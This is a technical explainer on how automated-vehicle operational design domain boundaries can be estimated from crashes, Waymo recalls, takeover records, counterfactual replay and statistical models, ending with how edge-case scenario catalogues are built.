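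NHTSA found the same pattern on a larger scale in the Autopilot investigation it closed in 2024. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of these for at least ten. Drivers could probably have taken over in many of these cases, so a collection of successful takeovers would omit situations that drivers could easily have seen coming.

In October 2024, NHTSA began to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In October 2025, the agency opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that vehicles with FSD active had run red lights or driven into opposing lanes. Among other things, it set out to examine whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. If they did not, even an attentive driver could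 not have taken over in time, so better supervision would not solve the problem.

Crashes are the most convincing evidence of a boundary, but they are a very incomplete sample of boundary crossings. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction makes the same error as one that runs the light and hits another vehicle. Crash files include only the second case, and they do not record how many times cars passed the same junction correctly.

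### What replaces the takeover in a driverless car

Without a driver, operators have to rely on other signals that the vehicle has reached a limit.

| Signal | What prompts it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance request | The system registers that it needs help | Situations it wrongly classifies as normal |
| Stop in a minimal-risk condition | The system determines that it should not continue | Situations it wrongly classifies as normal |
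| Report from a passenger, police officer or road worker | Somebody sees the vehicle do something odd | Errors without a witness, and usually the cause |
| Recall | The company or regulator identifies a safety defect | Limits that only cause delays or have not yet come to light |

In remote assistance, a person outside the vehicle gives the automated system information or suggests a path, while the system continues to drive. A minimal-risk condition is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Both resemble a takeover request because they depend on the system detecting its own difficulty.

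A boundary crossing in which no driver takes over can also resemble a cautious takeover. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions that Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions during a power cut. After the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo explained that its cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Many of these cars could therefore probably have crossed the junction correctly without confirmation. The delay arose in the remote service, which a driverless fleet also depends on.

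People outside the company can notice errors that the software does not register, but what they see may be far removed from the cause. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo near San Francisco when it approached a freeway work zone. He recalled that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. An engineer could use his account to find the right recording, but would still have to work out whether the car had failed to detect the cones or detected them and chosen the wrong path.

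A recall is slower, but the company has to describe the defect to NHTSA, and the description sometimes includes the road conditions involved. Recalls are therefore more useful for locating a boundary than many of California's disengagement reports. A robotaxi recall often requires no garage visit, because the company owns the cars and can update their software or restrict where they drive.

### Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes

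Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. The following spring, its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first six entries took place in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned work zones.

Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

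In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo gives two causes, which may have occurred together. The system prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the work zone, or it did not recognise the work zone. The first is a functional insufficiency in planning and the second is one in perception. In either case, the system may not have detected that it needed help, so a count of remote assistance requests could have missed these entries.

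Failing to handle the Phoenix closures is also harder to excuse than failing to handle the unannounced roadworks in the first section, because the closures were planned. The planners could have told Waymo, or Waymo could have looked up the closures. Part of the failure may therefore lie in how information about closures reached the vehicles, which no analysis of cameras or driving software would show.

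Waymo's amended recall report, submitted to NHTSA on 2 July, describes the remedy. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, prioritised them more appropriately over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its checks for planned closures and made more remote assistance available to a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

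Preparing for cars that still enter closed lanes was sensible, because some did enter them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, a group of three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

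Judging the software update by the 13 entries in the spring and the 11 in the autumn requires the number of closures that Waymo's cars passed in each period, which may have been much higher in the autumn. The entries are also not independent. The cars run similar software, so several that reach the same badly marked closure on the same night may all make the same mistake. Seven entries on one day could all result from a single set of cones. Still, the autumn incidents show that the update had not removed the limit.

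### California's freeway ban

The day after the Route 101 incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were conducting a traffic break, in which police hold back all lanes of traffic. Rivers reports that the Waymo drove briefly on the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. This was a kind of takeover from outside the vehicle, which would not appear in any record of disengagements.

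On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both regular service and driverless testing. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

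Waymo responded that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving and that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. According to Potter, the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They may have been rare per trip, but "isolated" is a less convincing description of the fault, since cars entered closed lanes in two states, both before and after the software update.

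To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The department has given no timetable. Meanwhile, Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so it will again have takeovers to study there, including those made as a precaution.

### What the recalls reveal

On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Each appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. When Waymo filed the manual traffic control recall, it had already fixed the cars' response to police hand signals with new software. At the end of November, it had no software fix for the closed lanes and kept the cars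 off freeways instead.

Two earlier recalls concerned different limits. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus but drove on before the bus had switched off its warning lights or retracted its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane it could not safely cross.

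| Recall filed | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moved off too early near a stopped school bus | New software |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane | Tighter weather limits and updated maps while it developed a remedy |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | New software, better checks for closures and more remote assistance |
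| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway rides |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | New software |

The flood and school bus cases show that detecting a hazard is not enough. The cars responded to the water and the bus, but they did too little or ended their response too soon. A catalogue that listed only "flooded road" or "school bus" would omit this failure.

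The responses also show two ways to close the gap between the declared and the actual boundary. New software can extend the conditions that the system handles safely, while weather limits and the freeway pause narrow the conditions in which the company allows it to drive. NHTSA records that every affected car had received the interim weather limits and maps by 20 April, more than two weeks before Waymo filed the flood recall. Narrowing the ODD is quick and probably the right choice while nobody understands the fault, but it does not enable the system to handle more conditions safely.

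### How a low crash rate can hide a limit

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence against concluding from these incidents that its cars are generally dangerous. According to Potter, the company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones over its driverless miles. Those miles had passed 100 million in 2025, and a reduction this large over that distance would be hard to explain by chance. Injuries are also a better measure of harm than the number of odd manoeuvres someone happened to film.

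But an average can be excellent when the system fails badly in a rare situation. The overall crash rate R is

R = (1 − f) · r₀ + f · r₁

where f is the share of miles driven in the rare situation, r₁ is the crash rate there, and r₀ is the crash rate everywhere else. As an invented example, suppose that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and robotaxis have 0.18 in ordinary conditions. Suppose also that robotaxis drive 1,000 of every 100 million miles inside closed lanes, where their crash rate is 100 times the human average.

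The ordinary miles would then produce about 18 injury crashes and the closed lanes about 0.1. The overall rate would rise from 0.18 to 0.181 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81.9%. Nobody could detect this change in crash statistics, even though a road worker in one of those lanes would be in serious danger.

The absence of collisions in the closed lanes is only weak evidence of safety, because there were so few entries. If each of the 11 autumn entries had a one-in-five chance of a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of no collisions at all. This calculation assumes that the entries were independent. If several cars entered the same closure under the same conditions, the evidence is even weaker.

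The injury comparison also probably reflects mostly city streets, because Waymo had offered public freeway rides for only about a year, with interruptions, when California banned them. A separate freeway comparison would be more relevant to the ban, but it would still mix closed lanes with far more open ones.

A more direct measure would be the number of entries divided by the number of closures the cars encountered. Waymo could not calculate this reliably from its vehicles' detections alone, because the count would omit any closure that the software failed to recognise. It would need to match the position of every car against the road authorities' records of when and where they closed each lane.

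## Estimating the boundary from takeover records

A takeover is much weaker evidence of a boundary crossing than an entry into a closed lane is. Many takeovers happen well inside the actual boundary, and some crossings happen without a takeover. An analyst can correct for both problems, but only with numbers that takeover records rarely contain.

### How many takeovers mark a crossing

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 one-minute segments of automated driving, and the car goes beyond its actual boundary in 100 of them. Drivers take over in 80 of those 100. They also take over in 297 of the other 9,900, for reasons such as wanting to leave at an exit or feeling nervous.

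| | Takeover | No takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No crossing | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 377 | 9,623 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 377 takeovers, or 21%, mark a crossing. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the underlying rates, with C for a crossing and T for a takeover:

P(C | T) = P(T | C) · P(C) / [P(T | C) · P(C) + P(T | not C) · P(not C)]

= 0.80 × 0.01 / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99) = 0.21

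The drivers in this example are about 27 times as likely to take over in a crossing as in any other segment. Even so, the share of takeovers that mark a crossing is low because crossings are rare, and it falls further as the system improves. If only 10 of 10,000 segments crossed the boundary, about 8 of 308 takeovers would mark a crossing, or less than 3%.

Real drivers also take over for other reasons much more often than this. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of everyday drives recorded to study when people switch automation on and off, contains 1,793 takeovers in about 89 hours with some automation active, or about one every three minutes. At this rate, 10,000 minutes would contain about 3,400 takeovers, and the 80 that mark a crossing would be only 2.4% of them.

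Asking drivers why they took over helps a great deal, because preference alone explained about half of the interventions in the Porsche study. If an analyst could correctly discard two thirds of the 297 irrelevant takeovers in the example, the share that mark a crossing would rise from 21% to 45%. Filtering takeovers cannot recover the 20 crossings that happened without one. Those are among 9,623 segments that look uneventful, and a reviewer would have to watch about 480 minutes of video to find each one.

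The calculation also assumes that the analyst already knows how common crossings are, which is usually the question. Turning it around gives an estimate. Let t be the share of all segments with a takeover, s the share of crossings in which drivers take over, and f the share of other segments in which they do. Then

P(C) = (t − f) / (s − f)

With t = 3.77%, s = 80% and f = 3%, the result is the correct 1%. With the same records, the estimated share of segments that crossed the boundary would fall to 0.35% if f were 3.5% and rise to 1.6% if f were 2.5%. An error of half a percentage point in the rate of irrelevant takeovers can therefore change the estimate by a factor of almost three. Staged failures give a rough idea of s, despite doubts about their realism, but f varies with the driver, the route and the instructions.

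Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a crossing. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers on identifying dangerous scenarios, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) argue that a system should tolerate some bad driving by others. If it cannot cope with a tolerable mistake, it has a functional insufficiency. If the other driver's behaviour goes beyond what the operational design domain (ODD) covers, the car has left its ODD. They consider the line between the two vague because nobody knows how to define an ODD completely. The distinction matters little for estimating the actual boundary, because the system fails to cope either way, but it matters more for deciding what to do about the failure.

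### Dividing by exposure

A count of takeovers in heavy rain means little without the distance driven in heavy rain. Suppose a second invented fleet has these records:

| Condition | Distance with automation on | Takeovers | Takeovers per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 400 km | 12 | 3.0 |
| Dry | 9,600 km | 90 | 0.94 |

Rain accounts for 12% of the takeovers but only 4% of the distance driven. The takeover rate per distance driven is 3.2 times as high in rain as on dry roads, although a list sorted by number of takeovers would put rain near the bottom.

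Twelve takeovers are not many, so the ratio is uncertain. If takeovers occur independently, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

3.2 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/12 + 1/90))

which runs from about 1.8 to 5.8. The 12 contributes far more to the uncertainty than the 90 does, so the fleet would learn little from more dry driving and a lot from another few hundred kilometres in the rain.

Rain may also coincide with other difficulties, such as darkness or heavy traffic. A regression model can separate them if the data contain enough of each combination:

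ln(expected takeovers) = ln(km) + β₀ + β₁ · rain + β₂ · night + …

Here exp(β₁) is the rate ratio for rain when the other factors stay the same. The term ln(km) adjusts for exposure. Road-safety researchers routinely use such models. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025) adjusts for the distance each driver covers in a week. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking and crash risk, multiplies the traffic on a road segment by the segment's length and the number of years observed.

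The simplest version, a Poisson model, assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. *From Lagging to Leading* uses a negative binomial model, which allows a larger variance, because its crash counts varied more than a Poisson model allows. Takeover counts probably do too, since one nervous driver or one badly painted junction can produce many takeovers. If the variance in the rain example were twice the mean, the interval would widen to about 1.4 to 7.5.

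The larger practical problem is that somebody has to label the uneventful driving as well as the takeovers. BATON suits this better than a collection of clips because it contains whole drives, and its route data include road type, speed limit and distance to ramps. But Wang and colleagues did not collect weather data, so calculating the rain ratio would require going back to the video.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, might do that work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses them to describe driving scenes by attributes from ISO 34503, plus some finer ones. When a condition is rare, false alarms would distort the ratio more than misses. In the example, if a model labelled half of the rainy driving as dry, the ratio would fall only from 3.2 to about 3.1. If it labelled 5% of the dry driving as rainy, the ratio would fall to 2.0, because 480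 km of dry road would be mixed in with the 400 km of real rain.

### When drivers switch off before the rain

Dividing by distance corrects for how much people drove in the rain with the automation on, but not for their choice of when to use it. Suppose the drivers in the second fleet covered 1,000 km in heavy rain and switched the automation off for the worst 600 km. Had they left it on, there would have been 10 takeovers per 100 km on that stretch. The true rate for all heavy rain would then be 72 takeovers in 1,000 km, almost eight times the dry rate. The recorded ratio is 3.2 because the records cover only driving in rain in which drivers were willing to use the system.

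Switching off early can distort the dry figure too. A driver who turns the automation off when dark clouds appear is still on a dry road, so the event counts as a dry takeover. If 20 of the 90 dry takeovers were of this kind, removing them would raise the ratio from 3.2 to 4.1.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. People who leave the system on in rain may watch it more closely and take over at the first small wobble. The takeover rate could then be three times the rate on a dry road, even though the car crosses its boundary no more often. The ratio of takeover rates equals the ratio of crossing rates only if drivers are equally cautious and attentive in both conditions.

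BATON provides indirect evidence that drivers decide when to use automation partly by how the road looks. Wang and colleagues trained models to predict whether a driver would switch automation on within the next three seconds. They scored the models by AUPRC, the share of a model's alarms that are correct, averaged over strict and lenient alarm settings. Random guessing would score about 0.148, the share of cases in which the driver did switch it on. A model using vehicle data scored 0.236, and adding video features raised this to 0.335. These results show that driving with automation on is not a random sample of all driving. They do not show that drivers avoid rain, because the video may mostly have helped the model recognise motorways.

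Habits also differ between drivers. When Wang and colleagues tested a model on later drives by the same drivers, the vehicle-data score rose to 0.454. Comparisons between rain and dry roads should therefore use the same drivers in both conditions as far as possible.

Recording manual driving as well shows when drivers choose not to use automation. If people use automation for 60% of their dry kilometres but only 20% of their rainy ones, an analyst should suspect that the rainy kilometres they automate are unusually easy. A manufacturer can also run the driving software in the background while a person drives, and check what it would have done in the rainy conditions where drivers avoid using it.

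### Replaying the event without the takeover

Neither these calculations nor the crashes that follow takeovers show whether a particular takeover was necessary. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites two analyses of the early Californian reports, in which 0.8% and about 0.6% of disengagements led to a crash. If safety drivers do their job, they prevent a crash in most of the dangerous cases.

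Counterfactual replay estimates what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo does it:

1. Engineers start a simulation from the car's recorded position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. They run the driving software on the recorded sensor data and calculate where the car would have gone.
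2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded movement with the output of a model of how people avoid collisions, since the person might have reacted differently to what the car would have done.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the type of object, the speed and the angle of impact.

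Waymo applied this to 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019. More than 99.9% of disengagements ended without simulated contact. The remaining 29 did not, which implies a total of more than 29,000 disengagements of every kind, including routine ones. Adding the 18 contacts that really happened, one of them in driverless operation, gives this picture:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
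|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as a car turning across another's path | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the Waymo, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. The simulated contacts are mostly conflicts with turning or merging vehicles, where a safety driver can avoid contact by braking or steering away. Someone who studied only the actual collisions would have concluded that the main problem was other drivers' failure to stop, and would have missed most of the situations where safety drivers may have been essential.

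The 99.9% is not the share of takeovers that happened inside the actual boundary, because a car can cross the boundary without touching anybody, for example by running a red light or getting stuck. Schwall and colleagues report that Waymo also looks for near-misses and other signs of trouble, which is a better test of whether a car has crossed the boundary than contact alone.

The result also depends, sometimes heavily, on the model of other road users. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross and resumes the earlier speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. A replay without the takeover that keeps the following car on its recorded path may produce a rear-end collision, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

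How quickly that driver would have slowed can decide the outcome. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the front car brakes to a stop. A follower that brakes equally hard after one second stops 5 metres short of the front car, but one that starts braking after one and a half seconds hits it. Waymo's published results use a single response for each situation, based on data from real collisions and near-collisions. A range of response times would give each takeover a probability of contact, which would be more useful for estimating a boundary. Schwall and colleagues mention this option but chose the simpler method for transparency.

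They also replayed each event with the software that was on the car at the time. Newer software would have given a better result, but Waymo's engineers had used these same disengagements to improve it. Replaying old takeovers with new software is a good way to check that a repair works on known cases, but a poor way to estimate how the system will do in new ones.

### From single conditions to a boundary

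A rate ratio for rain covers only one condition, but the boundary depends on combinations of conditions. A car might manage heavy rain at 40 km/h but not at 100 km/h. In 2020, Lee and colleagues proposed finding such combinations by estimating the risk in each one. Four of the five researchers also described the method in a patent, *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain* (Garcia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022).

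They start from a map and a range of environmental conditions that the company would like to cover. For each road segment under each condition, they add up the risk from every type of object the car might meet there:

risk = Σ severity × exposure × likelihood of failure

Severity is the expected loss, for example in dollars, if the system fails to respond properly to the object. Exposure is how often the car meets the object on that segment, and the likelihood of failure comes from testing the system. The ODD consists of the segments and conditions whose risk stays below a chosen threshold. In one of the patent's examples, a city block remains in the ODD in light rain, but a stretch of highway does not.

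Suppose, using invented numbers, that failing to respond to a pedestrian costs $5 million on average, and that in heavy rain this happens in one encounter in 5 million. A city street with one pedestrian encounter every 2 km then carries a risk of $0.50 per kilometre, and a motorway with one every 10,000 km carries a risk of $0.0001 per kilometre. A threshold of $0.10 per kilometre excludes the street from the ODD in heavy rain but not the motorway, even though the pedestrian detector fails at the same rate per encounter on both.

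Garcia and colleagues designed the method partly to avoid relying on safety drivers. They object that companies usually pick an area for business reasons, test there, and then declare the whole area the ODD, however often the safety drivers had to intervene. In their method, a person drives the route while the automated system processes the same sensor data without controlling the car. They also simulate other weather, for instance by changing the brightness of camera images. The test therefore doesn't depend on drivers' willingness to use the system, so it avoids the problem of drivers switching the system off before it rains.

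The formula cannot find the unknown bounds of an ODD, because an object type that nobody listed adds nothing to the sum. Multiplying by exposure can also hide a severe failure in a rare situation, as with the closed lanes in Waymo's overall crash rate. Takeovers are a useful supplement because a driver may brake for something not on the list.

More recent methods differ mainly in where they get the boundary from. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives the critical conditions from expert hazard analysis and fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. It uses these conditions to improve estimates of the system's uncertainty while it runs.

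Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the ODD directly from recorded conditions. Each recorded point known to be inside the ODD gets a bell-shaped function, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into a score for any new condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − αₙ(x))

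If two recorded points contribute 0.5 and 0.4 to a condition's score and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score exceeds a threshold. Points known to lie outside must score clearly below that threshold, so if one scores too high, the algorithm shrinks the function that contributes most and repeats the check. The resulting region can have almost any shape. A simpler method, which draws the tightest convex outline around the recorded points, may include conditions in the middle that the system can't handle.

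Christensen and colleagues tested this method on synthetic data and an aviation case, not on takeovers, which would fit it badly. It requires knowing which points are outside the boundary, but four in five takeovers in the first example happened inside it. Treating all takeovers as outside points would exclude conditions that the car handles well. The method also requires that no point be both inside and outside, but the Tesla driver who estimated that the car behaved the same way on 98 of 100 drives through a junction described such a point. Finally, the method gives a condition the same weight whether the vehicle encountered it once or ten thousand times.

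A statistical model of the probability of a crossing is more suitable for such data. For instance, an analyst who has used replay to label the crossings might fit

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −14 + 0.4 · rain + 0.05 · speed

where p is the probability of a crossing per kilometre, rain is in millimetres per hour and speed in km/h. (The coefficients are invented.) If the tolerable probability is 1 in 10,000, the boundary is the line where the formula gives that value. The car could then drive at 40 km/h in rain of up to 7 mm per hour, at 60 km/h in up to 4.5 mm, and at 80 km/h in up to 2 mm. Fitted to raw takeovers, the same model would instead describe where drivers stop being comfortable.

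### Whether the road predicts the takeover

If most takeovers marked a crossing of the operational design domain's boundary, the road scene and the car's movements should help predict them before the driver acts. BATON allows a fairly strict test of this, in which a model has to predict from five seconds of recordings whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds.

In the detection version, the model's inputs include the pedals and steering. For the anticipation version, Wang and colleagues withheld those inputs and cut off each recording that led to a takeover at least one second before the driver began to act. The table gives the AUPRC of the best model and the share of takeovers that the best models caught when set to raise one false alarm per hour.

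| Task | Random guessing | Best model | Takeovers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, with driver inputs | 0.120 | 0.514 | 28% |
| Anticipation, without driver inputs | 0.035 | 0.070 | 2% |

The detection models mostly recognised takeovers that had already begun. That could help a car hand over control more smoothly, but it provides no evidence about the boundary. Without the driver's inputs, the models did little better than guessing. Detection scored about four times its base rate and anticipation about twice. Because the base rates differ, this gap is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

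Wang and colleagues conclude that the remaining signals contain little information about coming takeovers, and suggest measuring gaze or physiology. They tried recordings of up to 60 seconds and several more elaborate models, and none scored above 0.070, so a lack of modelling effort is unlikely to explain the low scores. A lack of data is harder to rule out, because the anticipation test contained only 92 takeovers. On a second set of 160 takeovers, the best score was 0.102 against a base rate of 0.039. Wang and colleagues had used that set to choose model settings, which may have inflated the score, but the result looks more like a weak signal than no signal.

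The missing information may also be in the driver's plans. A driver may decide to leave at the next exit long before touching the wheel. The benchmark's inputs include how close the car is to a ramp, but not where the driver is going. If many takeovers are planned this way, adding the navigation route would probably improve the predictions more than adding a heart-rate sensor.

More important for the boundary, BATON pools all takeovers, so a model could anticipate crossings well and still score low overall. Suppose 3% of takeovers were crossings that a model could anticipate perfectly, and the other 97% were unpredictable. The model would score about 0.07, the same as the best score in the benchmark. There is no evidence that any model achieved this, but the low score doesn't rule it out. Wang and Zhou compared closing episodes with and without a takeover and found a modest link between late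 braking and takeovers, which suggests that narrower categories of takeover may be more predictable.

Separating these readings would require labelling the crossings in BATON, by replay or by asking drivers, and scoring the models on those alone. The answer would still apply mainly to cars in which openpilot steers and the factory cruise control manages the speed, because 96% of the recorded transitions came from such cars.

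### Narrowing, repairing or doing neither

*SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles* describes SOTIF risk as requiring both a triggering condition and a functional insufficiency. Engineers can address the risk by narrowing the ODD to avoid the triggering condition or by repairing the insufficiency. A cluster of takeovers justifies neither change until replay, video or the drivers' reasons show that at least some of the takeovers were ODD boundary crossings.

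For the fleet with 12 takeovers in heavy rain, the decision could go several ways:

| What replay and review of the 12 takeovers show | Decision |
|---|---|
| The car would have stayed in its lane every time | Neither |
| The camera loses the lane lines in heavy rain | Narrow the ODD, and repair if better sensing is feasible |
| The car drifts because of a planning error that also occurs on dry roads | Repair, because excluding rain would leave most of the problem |
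| The evidence is unclear, but a crossing could kill someone | Narrow for now and test in rain with safety drivers |
| The evidence is unclear, and the worst outcome is a short delay | Neither yet, but collect more driving in rain |

The last two rows differ because a mistake would be more serious in one case than in the other. The rate ratio could be anywhere between 1.8 and 5.8, so a company should plan for the upper end if lives are at stake. Otherwise, it can reasonably wait for better data.

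Narrowing the ODD works only if the car, or somebody responsible for it, can recognise the excluded condition in time. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* notes that cameras can perform poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, and recommends including lighting conditions in the ODD description. That limit is fairly easy to apply, because software can calculate the sun's position from the time and place. A rule against closed lanes is much harder to apply if the car doesn't recognise cones. The company then has to exclude something broader that the car can recognise, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways altogether.

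Broad exclusions rule out conditions the car can handle, and the usual way of writing an ODD makes them broader. In Shakeri's scheme, each statement compares one attribute with a fixed value, such as a speed below 60 km/h, so a list of statements cannot express a rain limit that depends on speed. A company that wants to exclude 4 mm of rain at 80 km/h must either lower the speed limit for dry roads too or exclude the same rain at 40 km/h, where the car handles it well.

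Narrowing a Level 2 car's ODD on paper may change nothing, since the owner can often switch the feature on anyway. ASAM, a standards organisation developing a format for ODDs, stresses that users need to know a system's true capabilities and limitations to avoid misusing it. If a condition is seriously dangerous and the car can detect it, it seems safer for the car to block the feature.

After a repair, the company needs evidence from new driving before it widens the ODD again, and a lack of takeovers is weak evidence. Even if careful review found no crossing in 400 km of heavy rain after the repair, the true rate could be as high as one in about 130 km at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 km would take about 30,000 km of heavy rain without a crossing.

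## How edge-case catalogues are built

When a replay confirms that a takeover was necessary, the company still has only a recording of one car on one road. To find out whether the same situation has occurred elsewhere, or to test a fix, engineers need a description that also fits other roads and that a simulator can run. An edge-case catalogue is a structured, searchable collection of such descriptions.

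### From a takeover to a catalogue entry

Suppose a test car is driving at 80 km/h towards a motorway lane closure at dusk. Yellow temporary lines lead traffic to the left, but the road crew has not removed the old white lines, which run straight into a row of cones. The car follows the white lines. When the cones are 40 metres away, the safety driver steers left.

The raw log shows that the automation switched off, perhaps with a short comment from the driver. The first step is to extract the relevant part of the recording. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes how TNO does this for StreetWise, its database of driving scenarios, and defines a scenario as running from the first relevant event to the last. Here, the scenario starts when the first roadworks sign comes into view. A clip that started ten seconds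 before the takeover would cover only the last 220 metres and might omit the sign.

The next step is to describe the scene. StreetWise uses object-level data, which lists the type, position and speed of each road user the car detected. This data takes up about a hundredth of the storage of raw sensor data and does not depend on the make of sensor. The road layout comes from a map. The method suits a car cutting in, but it could fail badly for the lane closure. If the car did not detect the yellow lines, they are missing from its data, and a map drawn before the roadworks won't show them either, so somebody has to watch the video to identify them.

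Tags make the entry searchable. StreetWise arranges them in trees, so that "driving forward" branches into accelerating, decelerating and keeping speed. A search for the general tag then also finds entries with the more specific tags. The entry also needs tags for the attributes of the operational design domain (ODD), such as road type, temporary structures and light.

Then the analyst states the suspected triggering condition: old and temporary lines are visible together and lead to different lanes. It is only suspected, because low sun might instead have hidden the yellow lines from the camera. A good entry separates what happened from the explanation, so a later reviewer can change one without the other.

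A search may now turn up four similar takeovers. Two happened at the same roadworks and on the same evening as the original, in cars with the same software, so all three count as one sighting. Another, in a different city, is a second sighting of the same type. In the fourth, rain had hidden the yellow lines, which is a different triggering condition and needs its own entry.

The entry also needs ratings for exposure and severity. Reviewers can't estimate exposure from takeovers alone, because it includes encounters that the car handles well. If they search 2,000 hours of driving and find four closures with contradictory lines, they estimate exposure at 0.002 encounters per hour, with a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.005. Severity is high because road workers may be behind the cones.

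In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, a review of methods for finding edge cases, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) recommend also rating how hard the harm is to prevent. This depends partly on how much time is left. At 80 km/h, for example, the car reaches the cones in 1.8 seconds. Rahmani and colleagues regard situations with low exposure and high severity as the prime candidates for edge cases. This is a reasonable way to search, but it would be a mistake to delete an entry because the situation turned out to be common.

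| Field | Entry for the lane closure |
|---|---|
| Clip | From the first roadworks sign until the car is settled in the left lane |
| Scene | Old white lines lead into cones, and yellow lines lead left |
| ODD attributes | Motorway, temporary structures, dry, dusk |
| Suspected triggering condition | Two sets of visible lines lead to different lanes |
| Evidence | In a replay without the takeover, the car hits the cones |
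| Sightings | Two, from four recordings |
| Exposure | About 0.002 per hour of driving |
| Severity | High |

### Scenario levels and file formats

The entry still describes particular roadworks. Engineers turn it into tests by writing the scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value.

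| Level | The lane closure |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car approaches a closure where old and temporary lines lead to different lanes |
| Logical | Speed 60–100 km/h; angle between the lines 2–10°; first cone 20–150 m after the lines split; old lines 20–100% as bright as the new ones; daylight to darkness; vehicle ahead at 10–100 m |
| Concrete | 80 km/h; 5°; 60 m; 90%; dusk; vehicle ahead at 70 m |

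With only five values for each of the six parameters, the logical scenario already contains 15,625 concrete ones.

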